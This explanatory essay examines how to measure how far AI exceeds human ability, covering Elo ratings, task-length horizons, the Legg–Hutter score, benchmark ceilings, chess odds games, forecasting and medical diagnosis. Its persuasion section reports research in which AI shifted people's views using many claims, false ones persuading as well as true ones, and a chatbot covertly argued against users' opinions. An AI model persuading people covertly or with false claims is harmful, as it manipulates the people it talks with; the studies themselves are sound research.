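An Elo rating comes from the results of contests. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Lead in points | Calculation | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−1)) | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
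| 800 | 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−2)) | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

Adding two rating leads together multiplies their odds. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so if A is 400 points above B and B is 400 above C, the formula puts A's odds against C at 100 to 1, even if A and C have never played each other. A system's rating can therefore keep rising past the best human's as long as it has opponents to play.

Chess is the clearest case. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. A 12-point lead gives an expected score of 0.517, barely better than even. In May, CCRL (2026), a group that runs tournaments between chess programs, rated the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. Taken at face value, that is 988 points above Carlsen, the same lead he has over a club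 player rated 1816. It gives Stockfish odds of about 295 to 1. At those odds, Carlsen could expect to draw roughly one game in 150 and lose the rest.

Stockfish is certainly far ahead, but the figure of 988 is rough. Elo ratings measure only differences within a group of players who compete with each other, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would leave every prediction unchanged. The human list is based on slow games between people, and the other on fast games between programs. Even among programs, the rating depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at Chess960, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and 3829 at a related variant called Chess324. The order at the top also differs, with a program called Reckless ahead of Stockfish on the Chess960 list and behind it on the Chess324 list.

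A match between people and programs would connect the lists, but only if the people sometimes won or drew. A player who loses every game could be 1,000 or 3,000 points behind, because the formula fits both. At the top of the scale, two players who make almost no mistakes will mostly draw, so their ratings stay close however different their methods are. A game that can be played perfectly therefore limits how far ahead any player can get, but this is not a limit on intelligence.

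Strong human players span a wider range of ratings in Go than in chess. During one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, climbed from a rating of 2400 to 4000 in about 25 hours. Redwood Research's comparison puts 2400 near the thousandth-best human and 4000 somewhat above the best. Nearly all of that 1,600-point gap is therefore within the range of strong human players, even though it gives the higher-rated player odds of 10,000 to 1. A rating of 4000 on this Go scale is only slightly superhuman, while in chess it would be more than a thousand points above the world's top human player.

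Outside games, the main problem with using Elo is finding a contest to score. Elo suits tasks with a winner, such as a debate or an attack on a defended computer network. It is less suited to tasks like designing a vaccine, where a judge would have to compare two attempts and might not be able to tell which was better.

### Task length and research speed

The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An AI with a horizon of one hour might finish such a task in five minutes, because the hour is how long people take. If t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the fitted curve has the form

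chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the Elo curve with tasks in place of opponents. When b is 1, a task ten times as long as the horizon has odds of ten to one against the AI, just as an opponent 400 points stronger would.

Time horizons are a good measure for systems below human level. They are measured in hours, which everybody understands, and a horizon of a week matters more for employment than one of a minute. But the length of a task depends on who does it. A programmer who knows the code may finish a task in an hour that takes an equally good newcomer a day. Long tasks are also expensive to time. Having three people attempt each of 20 month-long tasks takes five person-years of skilled work, and 20 ten-year tasks would take 600.

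The measure does not work above human level. An AI exactly as reliable as skilled people at tasks of every length would never fall below them, so its horizon measured against theirs would be infinite, and so would the horizon of any more capable AI. Also, a problem that no person could solve in any amount of time has no length to put into the formula.

Forecasters often measure powerful AI differently, by how much it speeds up research. If a laboratory with AI makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in four without it, the speed-up is fourfold. Progress in AI normally depends on growing numbers of researchers and chips. In Greenblatt's definition, four years of progress means what would have happened if those numbers had kept growing at the usual rate for four years, rather than staying at today's level.

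A speed-up in research can also be used to estimate ability. Suppose AI takes one calendar year to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best, while research is already running three times as fast as it would with people alone. Closing that gap took three years of progress at the human-only pace. A later calendar year containing six such years of progress would then add two more gaps of the same size, putting the AI ahead of the best researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. Ignoring the earlier acceleration would give six gaps instead of two, because the first gap would be counted as only one year of progress.

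Unlike an Elo rating, a speed-up has a true zero, so a tenfold speed-up is twice as large as a fivefold one. But it measures a whole laboratory rather than the AI alone. The same AI produces a smaller speed-up where chips are scarce or experiments are slow. If a tenth of the work is waiting for something AI cannot hurry, no level of intelligence can make the whole more than ten times faster. One brilliant system or many ordinary copies could also produce the same fivefold speed-up.

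### The Legg–Hutter score

The measures so far cover one profession, game or kind of work at a time. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence in general, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Genewein and colleagues, who include both of them, use their score to justify treating intelligence as a continuum. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

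Here π is the agent under test and μ is an environment, which is a world with a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit in K(μ) halves an environment's weight.

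A toy example with three environments, of 3, 5 and 10 bits, shows the effect of the weights. One agent earns 0.9 in each of the two simpler environments and 0 in the hardest. Another earns 0.8 in each of the two simpler environments and a perfect 1 in the hardest.

first agent: 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 + 0/1024 ≈ 0.141

second agent: 0.8/8 + 0.8/32 + 1/1024 ≈ 0.126

The agent that cannot do the hardest task gets the higher score. Real tasks such as running a company need far more than 10 bits to describe, and at 1,000 bits a task's weight has about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Two systems could be equally good at simple tasks, differ enormously in scientific ability, and have almost the same score. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set of tasks too broad could restrict it to those of present or future human interest. That would help with this problem but leaves open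 who would choose the tasks.

Nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment and there are infinitely many environments to try. The score is useful mainly because mathematicians know which agent would get the highest one. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised, considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, it gets the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues call this limit Universal AI. No computer can run AIXI, but better and better systems can approach it.

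AIXI is a way of learning, so it starts with no knowledge. Genewein and colleagues point out that the fair comparison is with a language model's design and training method, or with a trained model after AIXI has received the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually as the set of tasks gets wider.

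The scale has a top, AIXI, and people are below it. We don't know how far below, because nobody can place a human on the scale. The theory also gives no reason to think that a machine people could build would get near the top.

### "10,000 times smarter"

Company heads usually prefer a simple multiple. In June 2024, Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, said that AGI would be about ten times smarter than humans and that superintelligence, 10,000 times smarter, would arrive within a decade (Robson (2024), *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). He described creating superintelligence as his life's purpose (Daniel (2024), *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). In 2017 he had given a lower multiple, predicting that within three decades computers would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human (Pressman (2017),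 *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*).

A multiple only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, such as length. Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, because 0°C is just the point at which it freezes. IQ also lacks a true zero. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, explains that an IQ gives a person's distance from a group's average, which is set at 100, so someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Taken literally, Son's 2017 forecast means an IQ of 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above average at the usual 15 points each. Fewer than one person in 700 billion would score even 7 standard deviations above average.

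The Legg–Hutter score has a true zero, for an agent that never earns any reward. But it also has a maximum, so a system could score 10,000 times as high as a person only if people scored less than a ten-thousandth of that maximum. A human score that low seems unlikely, because simple tasks dominate the score and people are reasonably good at them.

Son might have meant something else that does come in multiples:

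| Reading | What 10,000 times would amount to |
|---|---|
| Speed | A year of human thought in about 53 minutes |
| Copies | The staff of a large company, each as good as one person |
| Effective compute | Four tenfold increases, or about four years of recent growth |
| Output | 10,000 times as many results a year, of whatever kind someone counts |

These are very different forecasts. Ten thousand copies of a typical worker might achieve less than the best existing research organisations. Giving an AI that matches the best human 10,000 times as much effective compute would, on Greenblatt's guesses, put it either 4.8 standard deviations beyond that human or level with the best person from 160,000 Earths. Measured by output, pocket calculators have long been more than 10,000 times faster than humans at arithmetic.

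Money is the easiest output to count. Brock cites press reports that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. But profits depend on demand as well as ability. Brock points out that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers the price of translation.

Altman's view of how intelligence grows is hard to reconcile with large multiples. He wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, every tenfold increase in computing and data adds the same amount of intelligence, and ten thousand times the resources would add four such steps. If Son's multiples refer to resources, his superintelligence would be three steps above his AGI.

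Altman's rule cannot support a claim that one system is twice as intelligent as another, because the zero point of a logarithm depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. A model trained with 10^26 operations scores 26 if we count single operations, but 6 if we count in units of 10^20 operations. Doubling its score would take 10^26 times the resources on the first count and only a million times on the second.

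Altman also wrote, in a passage Brock quotes, that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If so, a modest gain in intelligence could mean thousands of times the output, and Altman and Son could both be right about different things. But this is an empirical claim about the value of ability, and a logarithmic relationship between intelligence and resources does not support it.

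### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics reject the idea of measuring how far above humans a system is. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No existing measurement could produce that ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind rather than one that ranks above ours on a single scale.

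*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that intelligence can be meaningfully compared even if it has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every professional centre fielder is far better at it than an ordinary person because they are better at all of those skills. Similarly, an AI that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter under any reasonable way of combining them. A reader replied that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list for intelligence.

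This answers Kelly, but only for an AI that is ahead at everything. A jagged system is not ahead at everything, and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to stay jagged. They call a mind strange if it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern unlike the human one, sometimes within a single subject. It might have an insight no expert would reach and then make a mistake few people would make. To give such a system a single score, somebody has to list the kinds of task, weight them, and choose a rule for combining the results. One such scoring model might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give a very different number.

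For example, if the mathematician that cannot run a business improves from 10 to 1,000 in mathematics while its business rating stays at 1, its ordinary average rises from 5.5 to about 500, but its harmonic mean hardly changes. Whether the system has become ninety times better or hardly changed depends on which average is used, and nothing about the system itself determines which is right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a silly mistake doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, since a strange mind will make some, and that a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence about an AI's other abilities. In people, solving such puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but the same link need not hold in an AI.

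*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), begins its objection by arguing that humans are specialists in what their ancestors needed for survival and seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these.

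They are right that the human range is an arbitrary stretch of a longer scale, as Stockfish's rating shows. But when they call Carlsen bad at chess, they are comparing him with computers instead of humans, which doesn't provide an objective standard. They propose judging systems by how fast they learn new tasks. Time has a true zero, so it would at least make sense to say that one system learns ten times as fast as another. The result would still depend on whether learning is measured by time or by amount of practice. AlphaGo Zero passed the best Go players within two days of training, but it played more games in that time than a person could in a lifetime.

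The most basic objection, which Brock takes from the psychologist Joel Michell, is that intelligence may not be a quantity. A quantity needs amounts that add up, as lengths do, and not just an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Michell complains that psychologists began assigning numbers to intelligence without checking that it was more like length than like a place on the Mohs scale. If it isn't, there may be no fact about how much smarter than people an AI is, even when it is plainly smarter.

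Defenders of a general score reply that averaging over many tests reduces the influence of any one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and concluded that all the tests drew on something in common. The Legg–Hutter score averages over every computable task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical score, which adapts tests of human ability to AI and gives equal weight to ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%.

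GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it comes out ahead or level however the abilities are weighted, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. The lead is 30 percentage points with equal weights, 60 if only mathematics counts, and zero if only long-term memory storage counts, because both models scored nothing on it. A well-educated adult would, by design, score 100% on every ability. GPT-5 scores lower than that on eight abilities and the same on two.

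Kelly's conclusion is too strong, since some comparisons hold under any weighting. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that how far an AI is above people in general depends on the weights one chooses, although how far it is above them at chess or at finding flaws in software does not.

### Tests that run out

The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues also stops at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a system that outdid every living mathematician would get the same score. Most tests of AI have this problem in some form because they consist of a fixed set of questions. If 2% of an exam's questions have faulty answer keys, a system that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and that score doesn't show whether it could also answer much harder questions. Ceilings distort results even before any system reaches them. GPT-4 did so well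 on the verbal part of a graduate entrance exam that Greenblatt warned its measured gain over GPT-3.5 might be too low.

Researchers can get around a test's ceiling by linking it to a harder test. If models A and B take an easy test, and B, the better of the two, also takes a hard test with model C, then B's results let researchers compare A with C, much as Elo ratings compare players who have never met. Genewein and colleagues consider this method, known as benchmark stitching, a sound basis for extrapolation. It works as long as people keep writing harder tests, which becomes difficult once the AI knows more than they do.

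Stitching ranks AI systems but doesn't place people among them unless people take the same tests, which they often don't. The best people in a field are few and expensive, and may not want to spend a week on an exam. Greenblatt expects good measurements of how much people vary to be scarce even within the human range. Almost no measurements exist for groups. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and nobody is going to hire that many experts for a test. An indirect test would give an AI only what a field knew in 2010 and compare its results with what the field had found by 2020. Researchers would have to train a new model only on text from 2010 or earlier, because later text contains the answers.

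Unsolved problems avoid the ceiling, and in mathematics a computer can check the answer. They also provide a rough human baseline, because people have tried and failed to solve them, but we usually don't know how hard people tried. An AI that proves a conjecture open for 40 years has shown a much larger margin over people if hundreds of specialists worked on it than if a dozen people spent an occasional afternoon on it.

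## Working out what greater ability can achieve

What an AI can achieve with a given lead over people depends on how performance at the task responds to ability. The same lead can let it win every contest at one task and none at another.

### From general ability to results

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models how performance at a game depends on general ability, using a curve with three parts. Below a minimum level of ability, a player can't play the game at all, and a small improvement doesn't help. For example, a slightly brighter toddler still loses every game of chess. Above the minimum, performance rises steadily with ability. At some higher level it stops rising, because the player has nothing left to improve. Two superintelligent players will draw every game of noughts and crosses, as two careful ten-year-olds would.

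Let g be a player's general ability and E the player's skill at one particular game, both as Elo ratings. The curve is then

E = E₁ when g is below g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

E = E₂ when g is above g₂

where α is the number of points of skill at the game that each point of general ability adds. Suppose that α is 1.5 and that the thresholds g₁ and g₂ are 1,000 and 1,400:

| General ratings of the two players | Lead in general ability | Lead at the game | Odds for the better player |
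|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 1,000 | 400 | 0 | Even |
| 1,000 and 1,400 | 400 | 600 | 32 to 1 |
| 1,200 and 1,600 | 400 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 1,400 and 3,400 | 2,000 | 0 | Even |

The largest lead in general ability is worth nothing here, because the weaker player already plays perfectly.

Engels and colleagues checked the curve on a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 is sure to win, because the opponent must then say a number from 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are winning numbers, so whoever goes first can always win by saying 1. Engels and colleagues explained the rules to various language models, had each write a program to play it, and ran the programs against each other. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

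As expected, the weakest models' programs were about equally bad, better models wrote better programs, and once models had found the winning strategy, further ability didn't improve their programs. The results fit the curve less closely for the weaker models, perhaps because the votes reflect people's taste in answers as well as the models' intelligence. The straight line in the middle of the curve is a simplification.

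In this game, a child who knows the trick and goes first will beat any superintelligence. So before concluding that a more capable AI would win at something, we need to know how close people already are to the best possible performance.

### Chess without a knight

People play chess far below the best possible level, so a stronger program can put its extra skill to use. Handicap games show how much missing material that skill can make up for. Since 2024, volunteers who develop the chess program Leela Chess Zero have had it play strong players with one or more of its pieces missing from the start. A missing knight would normally decide a game between two equally strong masters.

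In March 2024, Leela played without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost clearly. That December it gave the same handicap to Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, and won clearly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference to a neural network that the volunteers had trained for handicap games. The earlier network was already far better than any person at normal chess, but it was worse at creating problems for an opponent from a losing position.

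| Opponent | Missing piece | Opponent's time per game | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2, 2, 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 6, 7, 1 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 |
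| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8, 1, 0 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

The match with Lenderman was unofficial, and its score comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Nakamura also lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

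The human's time matters as much as the missing piece. Benjamin, rated about 300 points below Caruana, beat Leela with an hour on his clock. Caruana, then second in the world, scored half a point out of nine in three-minute games. Blass and other members of a chess forum recorded both results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 against the top grandmasters in fast games, but like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela moved at blitz speed in both the fast and the slow games.

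Without a rook, Leela would lose to perfect play, so every point it scored came from a human mistake. Small mistakes were enough. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the program Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Greater skill makes up for fewer resources only as long as the other side keeps making errors, and people make fewer errors when they have time to think. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2400 when it plays without a rook, and for one rated about 2600 when it plays without a knight.

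*Intermediate Superintelligence*, published by the newsletter Second Thoughts in the days of GPT-4, used chess as evidence that superhuman ability has modest effects, because a computer playing without its queen could not beat the human champion. That claim is now doubtful for games played at one minute each. By January 2025 the chess program Leela had won 338 such games, drawn 50 and lost 58 on the website Lichess against opponents rated over 3000 for that speed. Nakamura only drew a match on those terms, but the best players came out ahead when given one extra second per move. In 2026 Leela's volunteers offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won by 20 points to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges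 on Lichess* (2026).

Skill can count for either more or less in real contests than in chess. A chess player can't hide pieces or add to their number, whereas in business or war the more skilful side can hide resources and gain new ones, which makes skill count for more. But the side with more resources may also be able to change the rules or refuse to play, which would reduce the advantage of skill.

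### Persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that few real tasks are like chess. At many others, they think, trained people already perform close to the best possible level, because chance causes errors that no amount of ability can remove. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests.

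*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to change their mind, then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

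| Persuaders | Points by which they shifted agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching didn't reliably make debaters more persuasive, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average.

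The AI's lead came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group of humans or AIs was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

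So this AI was better than people mainly because it was faster. For arguments of equal length, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the best people are close to the AI. But nobody who uses an AI to persuade has a reason to slow it down, and without that restriction it shifted opinions by about 50% more than the elite debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people acting against their own interests is harder to assess, because changing one's mind about a policy doesn't usually involve acting against one's own interests.

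The fourth experiment came a little closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. That is a large difference in skill, but people who give pennies to a children's charity may not think they are acting against their interests, and the result doesn't show that an AI could talk people into something they would regret.

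Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation on the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to find its own opportunities to raise it. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, and then divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used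 the ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

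The covert chatbot mostly lacked opportunities. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about economics. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard arguments for the intended side by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on those it reached was about

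0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The two models that Velez and colleagues used were themselves persuasive enough, moving opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate test with open conversations.

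A more capable AI might find more opportunities to persuade and use them better, but it would also have to avoid being obvious. Even though the technology was used with restraint, people in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less inclined to keep using it. The experiment covered one issue and one set of instructions, and a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might achieve more.

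### Forecasting

For forecasting, the part that chance plays can be written down. Forecasters commonly score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can reduce, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If a candidate's true chance of winning an election is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and a decent one who says 60% has one of 0.22. No AI could improve on the decent forecaster's expected score here by more than 0.01.

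But a "true chance" depends on what a forecaster could find out. Suppose that local polls and spending records that nobody has put together would justify a forecast of 95%. An AI that had read them all would expect a score of about 0.05, much better than that of the perfect forecaster in the previous paragraph. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore assumes that people have overlooked little useful evidence. They give a reason to expect a ceiling on forecasting, but that reason doesn't show how close people are to it.

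A small lead in accuracy can also be worth a lot. If betting odds imply that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, someone who knows the chance is 70% can pay 60 pence for a bet that returns £1 if the candidate wins. The average profit is 10 pence, or 17% of the stake, and an AI could place thousands of such bets.

### Diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, has a bigger lead over doctors. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as working like a panel of doctors. Several AI doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and check each other, and the system weighs the cost of each further test against its likely value. In October 2026 Microsoft published results on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The AI scored 83%, compared with 22% for doctors without reference material and 36% for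 doctors with textbooks and internet searches (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On cases from American emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The comparison group makes the AI's lead look larger than it is. These doctors were generalists, but hospitals give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams. The study therefore shows that the AI outperforms generalists on such cases, but not whether it outperforms the specialists who would normally handle them.

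The size of the lead also depends on how hard the cases are. The AI outscored doctors who had references by 47 percentage points on the journal's cases and by 33 points on the emergency ones. On complaints that doctors already diagnose correctly 95% of the time, even a perfect AI could lead by only 5 points. In a clinic where most patients have sore throats, an AI's average advantage would be small, even if its advantage were enormous for the one patient in a thousand with a rare disease.

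The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. A correct diagnosis can save a life only if it changes the treatment in time, which it won't do if the wrong diagnosis calls for the same drug or if no treatment exists. Microsoft has begun a study of real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

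### When thinking is not the slow part

A doctor who is better at diagnosis still has to wait for a blood test to come back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, generalised this point in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by suggesting that we ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much more a smarter mind would achieve at a task, given everything else the task requires. An economist can ask a similar question about how much more a farm would grow with one extra worker, and the answer depends on whether the farm is short of workers or of land.

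Other requirements often limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Particle physicists are short of accelerator data, and greater intelligence would help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Laws and public reluctance can delay a technology for decades after it works. Second Thoughts makes the same argument using the example of an assembly-line worker, who can't work faster than the line moves. It predicts that a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

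One reply is that a better mind needs fewer experiments. Suppose that a new drug takes ten years, divided as in the first row below. The other rows add one improvement at a time:

| What the AI contributes | Design | Laboratory | Patient trials | Approval | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Also, experiments so well chosen that a quarter as many are enough | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
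| Also, a drug that works so well that a short trial can prove it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In this invented example, thinking faster saves two years and thinking better saves five. The final year depends on the regulator, and an AI can shorten it only if people let it.

Another reply is that a better mind may find a different method. Second Thoughts illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15. How far does the fly go before they meet? The hard way is to add up the fly's endless series of ever shorter trips, but someone who notices that the cyclists meet after an hour can see at once that the fly covers 15 miles.

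Such advantages multiply in large projects. A poor planner who uses twice as many steps as necessary, and takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long overall. If a project has five levels of plans within plans, and poor planning doubles the time at each level, the project takes 32 times as long.

How much a better mind could gain depends on how many discoveries could be made from evidence people already have. Second Thoughts points out that the evidence for natural selection was available for centuries before Darwin explained it, and that physicists think general relativity might have come much later without Einstein, because no observation at the time required it. But these cases are famous because somebody found the answer, so they don't show how many others remain. Second Thoughts leaves open whether superintelligence would make even AI research 3 times or 1,000 times as productive.

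Amodei expected bottlenecks to matter a great deal at first and less over time, as AI found ways around them. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That would transform medicine, but it is only a tenfold speed-up, even though he imagined millions of copies of a mind smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

Mathematics has almost none of these bottlenecks. A proof needs no laboratory, volunteers or permit, and a computer can check it. Mathematics is therefore a reasonable place to see what greater ability achieves when little else limits progress, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the same AI would cure a disease.

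### What no amount of ability can do

Some constraints would bind any mind, however capable. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | If nobody can simulate an experiment accurately, it takes as long as it takes |
| Handling matter | Building things uses time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
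| Ignorance | Measurements are never complete or perfectly precise |
| Complexity | Some problems may need more computing steps than anyone could ever run |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

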